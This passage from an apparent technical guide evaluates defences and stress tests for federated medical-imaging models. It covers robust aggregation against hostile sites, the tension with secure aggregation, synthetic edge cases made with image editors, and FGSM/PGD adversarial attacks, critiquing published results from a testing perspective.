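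The trust system did work on the photographs. When 30% of the sites reversed their updates and multiplied them by five, it kept 33.4% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for the median and 5.4% for FedAvg. On the text, with the same share of hostile sites, the median did slightly better, with 21.6% accuracy compared with 20.7% for the trust system.

Most of the protection seems to have come from parts simpler than the memory, which smooths trust over rounds. With 20% of sites hostile, the full system scored 36.0% on the photographs, compared with 35.6% without the memory and 29.9% without clipping. A team testing a defence with several parts should switch them off one at a time, because clipping alone may be nearly as good as the full system and is far easier to explain to a hospital. These results come from three seeds and very simple models, with no medical data, so the size of each effect may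 not carry over.

### What the medical tests found

Three defences published in 2026 have been tested on medical data. Each defence's developers designed its tests, and all the federations were simulated.

| Source and defence | Data | Bad sites | Attacks and faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karami and colleagues: OptiGradTrust | Two collections of brain MRI scans, mostly ten sites | Mainly 30% or 40% | Enlarged, reversed or noisy updates; flipped labels; sites that turn hostile midway |
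| *FedAgain* | Three collections of kidney-stone images, 5 to 20 sites | 10% to 40% | Blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted images; corrupted updates |
| Alruwaili and Moulahi: FedSecure-Chain | 569 breast-tumour records, ten sites | 20% in the reported results | Flipped labels; hostile updates; a backdoor |

OptiGradTrust is the most elaborate of the three. It computes six signals for each update, including its length, its similarity to a trusted reference and its Shapley value, and a trained program turns these signals into weights for the updates. In a single-seed test with 30% of sites hostile, it averaged 96.6% accuracy on 6,983 Alzheimer's scans, compared with 95.4% for FLTrust. With 40% hostile, stronger attacks, fewer rounds and five seeds, OptiGradTrust averaged about 82.5% on the same scans. It averaged 67.9% on the second collection, which has only about 87 test scans.

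OptiGradTrust's benefit over plain FedAvg is much less certain. In one run with 40% of sites hostile, OptiGradTrust scored 89.1% and FedAvg 78.8%. But when Karami and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three seeds, 30% hostile sites and shorter local training, the gain disappeared. With updates multiplied by 20 and uneven data, OptiGradTrust scored 64.35% and FedAvg 64.30%. Karami and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, but FedAvg, which has no defence, preserved it equally well, so this experiment can't show that the defence had any effect.

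Another result suggests that the attacks barely affected the measured accuracy. Karami and colleagues had 10%, 20%, 40% and then 60% of sites reverse their updates, and OptiGradTrust's average accuracy was 64.35% every time. If six of ten equal sites reverse similar updates, a plain average moves the model in the wrong direction. A defence would have to recognise most of the attackers to prevent that, and OptiGradTrust detected them poorly. The accuracy therefore more likely stayed the same because the test was insensitive to the attacks than because the defence was perfect.

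The detection figures conflict too. Precision is the share of flagged sites that are hostile, and recall is the share of hostile sites that the defence flags. For enlarged updates on the smaller collection, one table gives a recall of 100% and another 47%, although the stated settings are the same. A third table lists precision and recall of 100% beside an F1 score of 80%. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so it should also be 100%.

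The most worrying result for a hospital is the 15% precision for reversed updates on the Alzheimer's scans, which means that about 85% of the flags fell on honest sites. Flagging sites at random would have been right 40% of the time, because 40% of the sites were hostile.

Attackers who know a federation's rule and adapt to it weaken many defences. When Karami and colleagues gave attackers a copy of one of the study's detectors, F1 fell from 57.9% to 33.1%. Accuracy stayed at 64.35%, but this is weak reassurance because FedAvg was just as accurate against the ordinary version of the attack.

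*FedAgain* uses a simpler score. Each site reports E, the current global model's error on that site's validation data, and the coordinator computes D, the distance between the site's new model and the global one. The site's trust is 1 / (E × D + 0.001). A site with E = 0.25 and D = 0.8 has a trust of about 5. If the lung centre's patients are harder for the global model and its update is larger, it might have E = 0.5 and D = 1.6, which would reduce its trust to about 1.25, a quarter as much.

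This design handles honest faults better than attacks. A hospital that has unknowingly swapped its labels will see a high error, report it and lose influence, but a hostile hospital can report an error of zero. Its trust is then 1,000, and if the other nine hospitals have a trust of 5 each, it gets about 96% of the total weight. A tester should submit this false report, which the paper's experiments do not include.

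The experiments averaged accuracy over seven sets of images of kidney stones outside the body. Three sets were taken with an endoscope and four with ordinary cameras.

| Corrupted sites | FedAvg | Median | *FedAgain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69.62% | 74.66% | 72.72% |
| 40% | 68.07% | 75.12% | 72.89% |

*FedAgain*, the developers' own defence, beat FedAvg but lost to the median. The median as the paper defines it does not require knowing the number of hostile sites in advance, although the developers discount its lead on the grounds that it does. Krum and the trimmed mean do need that number. On this evidence, a hospital worried about corrupted data has little reason to prefer *FedAgain*, except possibly in a federation of specialists, where it scored 75.00% and the median 73.98%.

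Comparing a defence with a rival rule is fair only under conditions the rival was designed to handle. When four of the ten sites reversed their updates on the smaller MRI collection, OptiGradTrust beat Krum by 12.4 points, but Krum needs at least eleven sites to withstand four hostile ones. The difference could also be due to chance, because the paper's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.205.

FedSecure-Chain screens updates for anomalies, uses Krum or the median to combine the rest, and logs a hash of each update on a blockchain. The log makes later tampering visible but does not show whether an update was sound. With hostile updates from 20% of the sites, accuracy reportedly fell from 94.2% to 75% without the defence and was 91.3% with it. The defence also reportedly reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 18.2%.

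A reviewer should not treat these figures as measurements, because Alruwaili and Moulahi write that they "adjusted" the attack success rates "to scientifically realistic values" and "adopt expected detection scores". The test set also has only 86 records, so each record accounts for more than one percentage point. In their conclusion, they call this kind of system "ready for clinical deployment", but their evidence does not support that claim.

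None of the three papers gives a figure that a hospital could rely on. They are more useful for showing what to check, most importantly whether the attack harmed the undefended model.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Almost every rule in this section needs the individual updates, but secure aggregation reveals only their sum. Nobody can use that sum to compute a median, find the nearest neighbours or measure a single update's length. A federation that combines secure aggregation with one of these rules therefore has to change either the rule or the aggregation protocol.

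The simplest change is to have each hospital's own software clip the update before masking it. This stops a unit error from swamping the average, but an insider who controls the software can bypass it. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs that let a hospital show its masked update is shorter than the limit without revealing anything else. These proofs restrict only length, so a reversed update of ordinary length still passes.

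Another approach divides the hospitals into groups and applies secure aggregation within each group. With five pairs, the coordinator would see five averages instead of ten updates. In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker and the lung centre are each paired with a hospital that sent 1.0, and the other six hospitals form pairs that average 1.0. The five averages are −4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and their median is 1.

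However, the attacker has also spoiled its partner's contribution, and three bad hospitals in three different pairs would control the median. Pairs also offer little privacy, because a hospital that learns its pair's total can subtract its own update to recover its partner's.

More powerful cryptography can compare updates while they stay encrypted. Karami and colleagues suggest computing the updates' lengths and cosine similarities this way, so that the coordinator would see only the final weighted sum. They call their system "partially compatible" with secure aggregation because two of its six signals, including the Shapley values, would need further cryptographic work. They have not tested any of this. Badidi and Elharrouss also say their system complements secure aggregation, but its first step computes the median of all the individual updates, and they leave the integration to future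 work.

Hospitals can always test the combined model, because that requires only the sum of their updates. Before accepting a new global model, several hospitals run it on their own validation records and reject it if the score drops sharply. This detects damage but doesn't identify the hospital that caused it. Repeating the sum without one hospital at a time to find the source would undo the protection of individual updates, because subtracting the sum of nine updates from the sum of all ten gives the tenth hospital's update.

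Whether to mask updates depends on which risk the hospitals fear more, a coordinator that tries to reconstruct patient data or a bad update that nobody can inspect. If they trust the coordinator and have a contract with it, they may accept unmasked updates, since accidental data errors are the more likely problem. If they keep the masks, the simulation must use them too, because testing the median on visible updates is irrelevant to a federation that hides them.

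### What a defence test must report

A fair test needs four sets of runs, with and without the defence and with and without the attack, all using the same seeds. Suppose the team tests the trimmed mean and gets these invented sensitivities:

| | FedAvg, no attack | Trimmed mean, no attack | FedAvg, attack | Trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary hospitals | 91% | 90% | 60% | 89% |
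| Lung centre | 88% | 79% | 58% | 78% |

The harm prevented is the difference between the two runs under attack, which is 29 points at the ordinary hospitals and 20 at the lung centre. This figure is informative only because the attack clearly damaged the FedAvg model. If FedAvg had scored 90% under attack, the team would have to plant a stronger fault to assess the defence.

The difference between the two clean runs shows how much sensitivity is lost to the trimmed mean when nobody attacks. The ordinary hospitals lose one point and the lung centre loses nine. The example plan requires a sensitivity of at least 85% at every hospital, so the trimmed mean fails at the lung centre even without an attacker. An average over the nine honest hospitals would have shown a loss of about two points. Most federations will run nearly all their rounds without an attack, so this loss matters as much as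 the protection.

The team should also count how often the defence rejects updates from each honest hospital, because a low overall rate can hide the frequent exclusion of one site. Over 50 rounds, nine honest hospitals send 450 updates. If the defence rejects 45 of them, the overall rate is 10%. If 40 of those 45 came from the lung centre, the defence has excluded that hospital from 80% of the rounds.

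Some rules never reject a whole update, so the team can instead measure how much of each hospital's update they discard. With ten hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value for each parameter discards 20% of all values, even when every hospital is honest. If all hospitals were alike, each would lose about that share. A hospital that loses 70% has either a fault or unusual patients, and its staff should look at the data before the federation adopts the rule. For defences that assign weights, the team can compare each hospital's average weight with its weight under FedAvg.

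## Testing rare events with real and synthetic edge cases

An edge case is a valid but uncommon input, such as a rare presentation or an unusual scanner setting. In phase 4 of the example plan, the team tests the trained pneumothorax model on edge cases. Real edge cases are scarce, so even a perfect score on them may be weak evidence that the model handles such inputs reliably.

### How much a perfect score proves

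Suppose the model finds all 60 test cases of an unusual pneumothorax. A model that misses 5% of such cases would find all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The perfect score therefore makes a miss rate above 5% unlikely, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 4%.

A model with a miss rate of p finds all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, because a surgeon who has never seen a complication may not have operated often enough to see it.

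In the example, the ten hospitals together take 200,000 X-rays a year. If one in 5,000 shows the unusual presentation, they see 40 cases a year.

| Cases, all found | Miss rate still possible | Time to collect the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | 2.5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 years |

A single miss would raise the number of cases needed in the last row to 473. Collecting that many to show a miss rate under 1% would take almost 12 years.

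The plan's gate for this phase is less strict, requiring the model to find 80% of the real cases, or 32 of 40. But a model with a true detection rate of only 70% would reach 32 by luck about one time in nine. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at least 80%, the team has to require 37 of 40.

These calculations treat every case as independent. Five X-rays of one patient on consecutive days are closer to one case than to five, so the team should count patients rather than X-rays.

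*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises reporting only an upper limit when no event has occurred, and recommends combining the data with what people already know. For example, the team may know that the model misses 10% of ordinary pneumothoraces and have no reason to expect better results on unusual ones. It could treat this as equivalent to 2 misses in 20 earlier cases. After 60 more cases without a miss, the total is 2 misses in 80, so the best estimate of the miss rate is 2.5%, or one missed patient a year. The upper limit rises to about 6%, so here the earlier knowledge makes the perfect score less reassuring. Counting that knowledge as 20 cases is a judgement, and the team should write it down before the test.

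### Collecting real cases without moving them

Hospitals can avoid the seven-and-a-half-year wait by searching their archives. Eight years of X-rays from the ten hospitals would contain about 320 cases. The 100,000 training images would include about 20 of them, which leaves 300 for testing.

A search of old radiology reports finds only the cases that a radiologist recognised and described. The cases that radiologists overlooked are probably the hardest, so the model's score on the rest will be too high. Hospitals can recover some of the overlooked cases by looking for patients whose pneumothorax appeared on a CT scan soon after an X-ray that the radiologist had called normal.

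The hospitals can then test the model without pooling these images. In federated evaluation, the coordinator sends the finished model to each hospital, which runs it on its own cases and returns only the scores. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform for this. MedPerf packs the software into three containers, which are bundles of code that run the same way on different computers:

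1. The first container converts the hospital's records into a common format, checks them for corruption and computes summary statistics.
2. The second contains the trained model and produces a prediction for each record.
3. The third compares the predictions with the hospital's labels and writes the scores to a file.

A committee defines the task, the labelling method and the scores in advance. Staff at each hospital then run the containers and review the results. The model can run without a network connection, and MedPerf uploads the scores only if the hospital approves. Scores usually reveal far less about patients than training updates do.

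With rare cases, however, even a score can reveal something about a patient. If a hospital reports that the model found three of its four cases, it has disclosed a very small count. The hospitals could use secure aggregation here, since the team mainly needs the total number of cases and the total number found. The team should add up counts instead of averaging percentages. If the model finds 9 of 10 cases at one hospital and misses the only case at another, the percentages average 45%, although the model found 9 of 11 cases, or 82%.

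The largest published test of this approach is the 2022 FeTS challenge, in which 32 institutions on six continents evaluated 41 models that outline brain tumours. According to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), the models did well on average but failed on individual patients. The top-ranked model had failures both at hospitals that had contributed training data and at those that had not. One common error was missing a small spot of tumour separate from the main one. The testers had not planted these cases, so federated evaluation can reveal failures they did not think of.

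Setting up the software took several weeks, mostly because hospitals had different systems and the organisers had to solve problems by email and video call. Five institutions could run only some of the models. Computing time was a smaller problem, since running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind MedPerf, reports that 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study by August 2024. An MLCommons working-group leader called data preparation "a major bottleneck".

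One of the FeTS organisers also checked the labels of 1,201 test cases and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Most were in tumour outlines, and yes-or-no labels may be wrong less often. But if even 3% of 300 supposed cases of the unusual pneumothorax are mislabelled, a perfect model will appear to miss nine patients, and the team can't show a miss rate under 1%. At least two radiologists should therefore confirm every case before the team runs the model on it. If they review only the cases the model missed, they will remove label errors that count against the model and leave those that count in its favour.

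Reviewers may not have time to check every case. In FeTS, the 20% of cases where a leading model agreed least with the labels contained 54.4% of the major errors. Reviewers could start with those cases, but they would miss almost half of the major errors if they stopped there.

The FeTS organisers also had too little information about individual patients to explain many failures. For each missed pneumothorax, the hospital should record the scanner, the patient's position and the size of the air pocket, and a local radiologist should describe the image.

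### Simulating another scanner

When there are too few real cases, the team can make synthetic ones. The simplest method is to change an ordinary image with a formula, as MedFL-Stress did with contrast, brightness, noise and blur. To increase contrast by a factor of 1.7, for example, the software multiplies each pixel's distance from the average brightness by 1.7. If the average is 100, a pixel with a brightness of 150 changes to 185.

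These changes are easy to make and repeat, but they may not resemble anything a hospital will encounter. Developers also often train models on similar changes to improve robustness, so a model may pass the test because of that training.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate real differences more closely in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained a generative model on images labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The model breaks an X-ray into hidden variables that describe the individual patient. When a tester changes the scanner label from one make to another, the model rebuilds the image from the same hidden variables. The result should show how the other scanner would have recorded the same chest.

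Stammel and colleagues checked their synthetic test against real images, which few studies of such tests do. They trained nine pneumonia detectors on X-rays from Philips scanners and nine on X-rays from IDC scanners. They then measured how each detector's score changed on real images from the other make and on generated ones. The score changes on real and generated images had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five simple image alterations.

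The high correlation is limited evidence, because a test could produce one by capturing only the difference between the two groups of detectors. Those trained on IDC images got worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images got better on IDC images. Stammel and colleagues also report a Kendall's τ of 0.49. This statistic compares the order of two lists and equals 1 if they agree completely. If the generated images had correctly separated the two groups of nine detectors but ordered them randomly within each group, τ would have been about 0.53. The generated images therefore seem to have predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but not which detector would handle it best.

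The method also worked less well on mammograms, with a correlation of 0.69. It predicted the right direction in 96% of model-scanner combinations but underestimated the size of the drop, especially for one older scanner. For that scanner, its average error was 0.031 on the AUC scale, hardly better than the 0.033 for a simple brightness correction.

The generative model had to train on images from the target scanner, but those images didn't need diagnoses. A hospital can therefore use this method to prepare for a scanner that another hospital in the federation already has, but not for one that nobody has used.

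### Editing a disease into or out of an X-ray

Other generative models change one finding in an image and leave the rest unchanged. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. The model learns to remove noise from images step by step, guided by a text description. To edit a real X-ray, RadEdit adds noise to it and then removes the noise using a new description, such as the phrase radiologists use for a normal chest.

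The tester also draws two masks. The edit mask marks the area that should change, for example the collapsed part of the lung. The keep mask marks what must stay the same, and RadEdit restores this area after every step. The model may adjust the rest of the image slightly to avoid a visible border around the edit. The keep mask is necessary because the diffusion model has learned that certain findings occur together. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an editor without masks to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain.

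The RadEdit paper used image editing to test whether pneumothorax detectors had learned to recognise drains. Only 1% of images in the dataset showed a drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set contained 16 such images. Editing pneumothoraces out of other images with drains produced 628 more.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested a COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative training images came from different hospitals, so it could use a hospital's markings as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive images but kept the markings. For comparison, they trained a second detector for each task on data that made the shortcut less useful or gave the model more information about the images.

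| Test images | First detector's accuracy | Second detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, real | 99.1% | 74.4% |
| COVID-19 removed | 5.5% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, real | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 17.9% | 81.7% |

The first COVID-19 detector had evidently learned to recognise which hospital the data came from. A federated model could do the same when one hospital supplies most of the examples of a rare disease.

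The first pneumothorax detector raised a false alarm on about 82% of the edited images, although its ordinary accuracy was as good as the second detector's. The experiment measured only false alarms, but a detector that relies on drains might also miss patients who don't have a drain yet, and these patients most need a quick diagnosis. To test for that, the team would have to edit out the drain and keep the pneumothorax.

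Among newer editors, InstructX2X (2025) follows written instructions but restricts changes to one region, PRISM (2026) edits diseases and medical devices at high resolution, and RadCF (2026) adapts general image models to X-rays. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) propose an editor that learns where to make the change, so nobody has to draw a mask for each image. The editor then copies the original pixels back everywhere else.

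Afaq and Raza had two readers judge 240 edits by the new editor and 240 by RadEdit, without knowing which had made each edit. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, left other findings alone and looked realistic enough. The new editor produced valid edits in 93.3% of cases and RadEdit in 82.1%. The new editor made an unrequested change in 1.7% of cases and RadEdit in 7.1%.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because this is a preprint, the developers of one method ran the competing method themselves, and the images came from a single source. The test also covered six fairly common findings. An image-editing model learns what a disease looks like from its training images, so it will probably be least reliable for the rare presentations that the team most wants to add. Editing is better suited to rare combinations of common features, such as a drain without a pneumothorax,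 than to diseases that rarely appear in its training images.

### Altering health records

For models that read health records instead of images, a tester can change the numbers directly. For example, the tester can take the record of a stable patient who breathes 16 times a minute, lower the rate to 12, 8 and then 4, and check whether the predicted risk of death rises sharply, as clinicians agree it should. Nobody knows the exact risk for this invented patient, but the test only checks how the prediction changes, so it doesn't need a true outcome.

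Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict deaths in hospital and survival with cancer on constructed cases in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. The hospital models failed to recognise 66% of cases with critically abnormal vital signs and similar evidence of severe decline, according to *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* in Becker's Hospital Review. They raised no alert for very slow breathing or low blood sugar, and they overestimated the risk from moderate injuries and underestimated it for severe ones, TechTarget reported.

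The 66% is a share of the test cases, not of real patients, and would have been different if the researchers had chosen more or fewer extreme values. It is still alarming, because a model meant to warn of deterioration should respond to a patient who has almost stopped breathing.

Changing one value at a time can create impossible patients. For example, a patient taking four breaths a minute without a ventilator will not keep normal oxygen and carbon dioxide levels for long. A clinician should decide which other values must also change. The team should also check whether the software cuts off extreme values before they reach the model, because in that case the fault lies in the preprocessing.

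### Checking the synthetic cases

If a model fails on a synthetic image, the problem may be the model or the image. The team can use four checks to tell which, and should finish as many as possible before seeing the model's scores. Otherwise, it will be tempted to throw out the images that make the model look bad.

Clinicians should review the images without knowing which are real. The team might mix 50 edited X-rays with 50 real ones and ask two radiologists whether each image shows the unusual pneumothorax, whether anything else looks wrong and whether it looks synthetic. A radiologist who can't tell the difference will sort about 50 of the 100 correctly, and would sort 60 or more correctly only about 3% of the time. If one does score that high, the edited images probably differ visibly from the real ones.

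The two radiologists should answer separately so the team can measure how much they agree. Afaq and Raza used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.82 for the new editor's images and 0.75 for RadEdit's.

Even a few real cases are useful for checking synthetic ones. Suppose the model finds 30 of 40 real cases (75%) and 285 of 300 synthetic ones (95%). With 40 cases, the true sensitivity on real images could plausibly be from 59% to 87%, so chance does not explain the difference, and the synthetic cases are too easy. If the model had found 70% of the synthetic cases, they would have passed this check, but the radiologists should also compare what the missed cases look like in each group.

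Artefacts are traces of the editing process that a model may detect even when people don't. The team can check for them by running ordinary X-rays through the editor without asking for any change. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the originals but 12% of the processed copies, the processing affects the result.

Pérez-García and colleagues used their second detectors for a similar purpose. The second COVID-19 detector scored about the same on real and edited images, so artefacts are unlikely to explain the first detector's sharp drop in score. The pneumothorax result is harder to interpret because the second detector's accuracy fell by 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to some remaining reliance on drains, but faulty edits could also be responsible. Afaq and Raza found that about 18% of RadEdit's edits to other images were invalid. If the same rate applies here, invalid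 edits could explain nearly all of the second detector's false alarms, which affected about 18% of the edited images, but they could not explain the first detector's, which affected 82%.

RadEdit also filters its edits automatically. It converts the image and its description into lists of numbers before and after the edit, and discards the edited image if the image's numbers and the description's numbers change in different directions. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that this filter relies on another model, which may be biased, and that it does not detect the artefacts they saw with other editing methods.

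Last, the team should check that the synthetic cases are separate from the training data. As with duplicated records, the team should set the test patients aside first and edit only those patients' X-rays. The generative model that edits the images must not have trained on these patients either, because it might reproduce memorised details. Stammel and colleagues kept their test patients out of the training data for both the classifiers and the generative model.

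Developers sometimes add synthetic images to the training data when real ones are scarce. If they use the same image editor to make the training and test images, the model can learn to recognise the editor's traces. It may then find every synthetic pneumothorax and still miss the real ones. The team should test such a model with images from a different editor and give more weight to the real cases.

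Synthetic images can still identify patients, because an editor changes only part of a real X-ray. Afaq and Raza advise checking for memorised patients before releasing edited images or the editor. Hospitals can avoid sharing the images by installing the editor at each site and returning only the scores, as in federated evaluation.

### Why synthetic cases cannot give an error rate

A tester has to think of a possible failure before making images to test for it. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, which requires someone to study the data, guess where the model might fail and then build the test. For example, a team won't edit images to check whether a model relies on drains unless someone suspects that it does.

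Synthetic cases can't establish how often the model will fail in practice. The rule of three applies only to cases that represent the patients a hospital will see, whereas a set of 300 edited images reflects what the tester chose to create and how the editor tends to alter images. If the team made all 300 from 20 patients, the set covers only 20 different chests.

The mix of cases matters as much as their number. In this invented example, the team has made three versions of the unusual pneumothorax:

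| Version | Model misses | Share of real patients, guess A | Share of real patients, guess B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| Small | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Behind the heart | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The model would miss 6.7% of patients under guess A and 21.9% under guess B. More synthetic images would make these estimates more precise, but only data from real patients can show which guess is right. There may also be another possibility that the team has not thought of.

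Both objections are correct, but they mostly limit what a team can conclude from a good score. A bad score is more informative. Once radiologists have confirmed that the edited images are sound, a few dozen false alarms on X-rays with drains are enough to show that the model confuses drains with pneumothorax, though not how many patients this defect will affect.

Edited images can also isolate the cause of a model's score, which is difficult with real patients. Patients with a chest drain differ from those without one in many other ways, such as how ill they are and whether they can stand for the X-ray. An edited pair shows the same chest with and without the drain. If the model's score drops sharply whenever the drain is removed, the drain is the likely cause.

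The team can use the same pairs to compare versions of the model, for example before and after retraining. The team can also edit in air pockets of different sizes to find the size at which the model starts to miss them. Radiologists can then judge whether a pneumothorax of that size would be dangerous.

The team should ask people outside it to suggest failures it might not think of. Radiologists can list the cases that trainees get wrong, and technicians know which scanner settings cause trouble. Cases the model missed during federated evaluation are another source, because they come from real patients and can include failures nobody imagined.

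Synthetic failures can guide the search for real cases. If the model misses most of the edited X-rays with air behind the heart, the hospitals can search their archives for that presentation first. If they find 40 real cases and the model detects only 22 (55%), it falls short of the 80% detection rate the plan requires, regardless of its score on synthetic images. After retraining, the team can use the old edited pairs to check whether the defect has shrunk, but it needs new real cases to decide whether the model passes.

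## Testing adversarial inputs at the time of use

The edited X-rays in phase 4 show a different finding from the originals. In phase 5, the team makes much smaller changes, which leave the finding unchanged but push the finished model towards a wrong answer. An X-ray altered this way is an adversarial input.

### How small the change must be

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. The altered image x′ is adversarial if

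f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. The team should count only images that the model classified correctly before the change, because otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would look like successful attacks.

Medical studies usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a limit of 0.02 lets each pixel change by up to 1% of the full range, or two to three steps out of 256 grey levels. If they run from 0 to 1, the same limit allows twice as much, so a test report has to give the range of pixel values along with the limit.

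The formula assumes that y is still the correct label after the change. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* includes this assumption in the definition, which covers only small changes that leave an input's meaning intact. A large budget could allow changes that hide the thin line marking the edge of a collapsed lung. A radiologist would then miss the pneumothorax too, so the test would no longer measure a weakness of the model.

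### One-step and repeated gradient tests

Small pixel changes that rarely matter when they are random can change a model's output when an attacker chooses them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 50,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and flags the X-ray if the total is above zero. Half the weights are +0.001 and half are −0.001, and an X-ray with a pneumothorax scores 0.3. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises the rest by 0.01. The score drops by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5, to −0.2, and the model misses the pneumothorax. If the attacker shuffles the same changes randomly across the image, their effects nearly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.002.

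A neural network has no single weight per pixel, but the tester can calculate a gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the model's error on the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the error.

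The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

If a pixel has changed by more than ε, the clip function brings it back within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks against three medical models in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). With 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02, the attack reduced the accuracy of the model that detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays from 94.9% to 0%. When they prepared the altered images on a separately trained model of the same design, accuracy fell to 15.1%. An attacker may therefore do great damage without a copy of the target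 model.

### What one compromised site gives away

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a site's copy of the FedAvg model helps an attacker. They divided non-medical datasets among 40 simulated sites and compared attacks by participants, who used their own copy of the model, with attacks by outsiders, who used a substitute model.

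| Data | Accuracy without attack | Attack by an outsider | Attack by a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| Photographs of celebrities | 78% | 13% | 0% |
| News articles | 61% | 25% | 0% |

The outsiders had an unrealistic advantage because their substitute model came from a second run of the same federated training, which used hospital records that a real outsider would not have. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) found that attacks transfer much less well between models of the same design if those models learned from different images. Private training data therefore gives a hospital some protection against outsiders, but a federation loses that protection as soon as an attacker copies the model from any one site.

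Participants also see how the model develops. *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023) reports that information from earlier global models makes altered images more likely to cause errors at other sites. A test should therefore give the simulated insider the models from past rounds as well as the final one.

### The most detailed medical test

In *Secure yet fragile* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Fime, Samiha and colleagues tested four ways of training a medical model across five simulated sites. They used three MedMNIST datasets, which show organs on CT scans, bowel tissue and kidney cells. They built their model on CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million images with their descriptions. They froze CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained only the final classifier.

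Besides FedAvg and FedBN, they tried FedProx, which discourages local models from moving far from the global one, and FedPer, which keeps a separate classifier at each site. They attacked each model with FGSM, PGD and two variants of PGD, using budgets of 0.01 (weak), 0.03 (medium) and 0.05 (strong). The table below gives each model's accuracy on clean images and under weak PGD.

| Method | Organs, clean | Organs, attacked | Bowel, clean | Bowel, attacked | Kidney, clean | Kidney, attacked |
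|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 77.0% | 84.7% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 3.7% |
| FedProx | 76.1% | 5.6% | 75.5% | 5.0% | 46.0% | 0.1% |
| FedBN | 72.9% | 2.8% | 72.9% | 1.5% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| FedPer | 40.8% | 0.8% | 75.8% | 0.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |

Under strong PGD, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 49.1% on organs, 12.4% on bowel tissue and 0% on kidney cells. The other three methods scored below 0.3% on every dataset.

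The strongest attacks changed the images visibly by the paper's own standard. Fime and colleagues compared clean and altered images using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. They treated changes as imperceptible if the score was at least 0.85. With the strong budget, scores were between 0.64 and 0.75. The medium budget met the threshold on organs and bowel tissue but not on kidney cells, where the score was 0.82. The weak budget met it on all of them, so the results in the table above are the most relevant.

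Even these results may understate the danger, because the repeated attacks (PGD) used steps that were too small. Ten steps of 0.0006 can move a pixel by at most 0.006, although the weak budget allows 0.01, and the medium and strong attacks had the same problem. A properly tuned repeated attack should normally do at least as much damage as a single-step attack such as FGSM. The small steps may explain why weak PGD did less damage than weak FGSM, which reduced FedAvg's accuracy on organs to 66.3%.

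The images are also a poor stand-in for hospital X-rays. MedMNIST's standard images measure 28 by 28 pixels. Fime and colleagues enlarged theirs to 224 by 224 without stating the original size, and enlarging an image adds no detail. They also did not train a model on pooled data for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether federated training made the models more fragile. The three models that Finlayson and colleagues attacked were not federated, and their accuracy also fell to 0%.

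The frozen encoder matters more, because the ranking reversed when Fime and colleagues retrained the encoder as well and repeated the test on organs. Under strong PGD, accuracy was 89.3% with FedBN, 82.1% with FedPer and 74.8% with FedProx, but only 2.4% with FedAvg. Under weak PGD, FedAvg's accuracy was still only 5.2%, although the reported attack success rate was 8.8%. If that rate is the share of predictions that changed, as the other figures suggest, the FedAvg model was probably already inaccurate without an attack.

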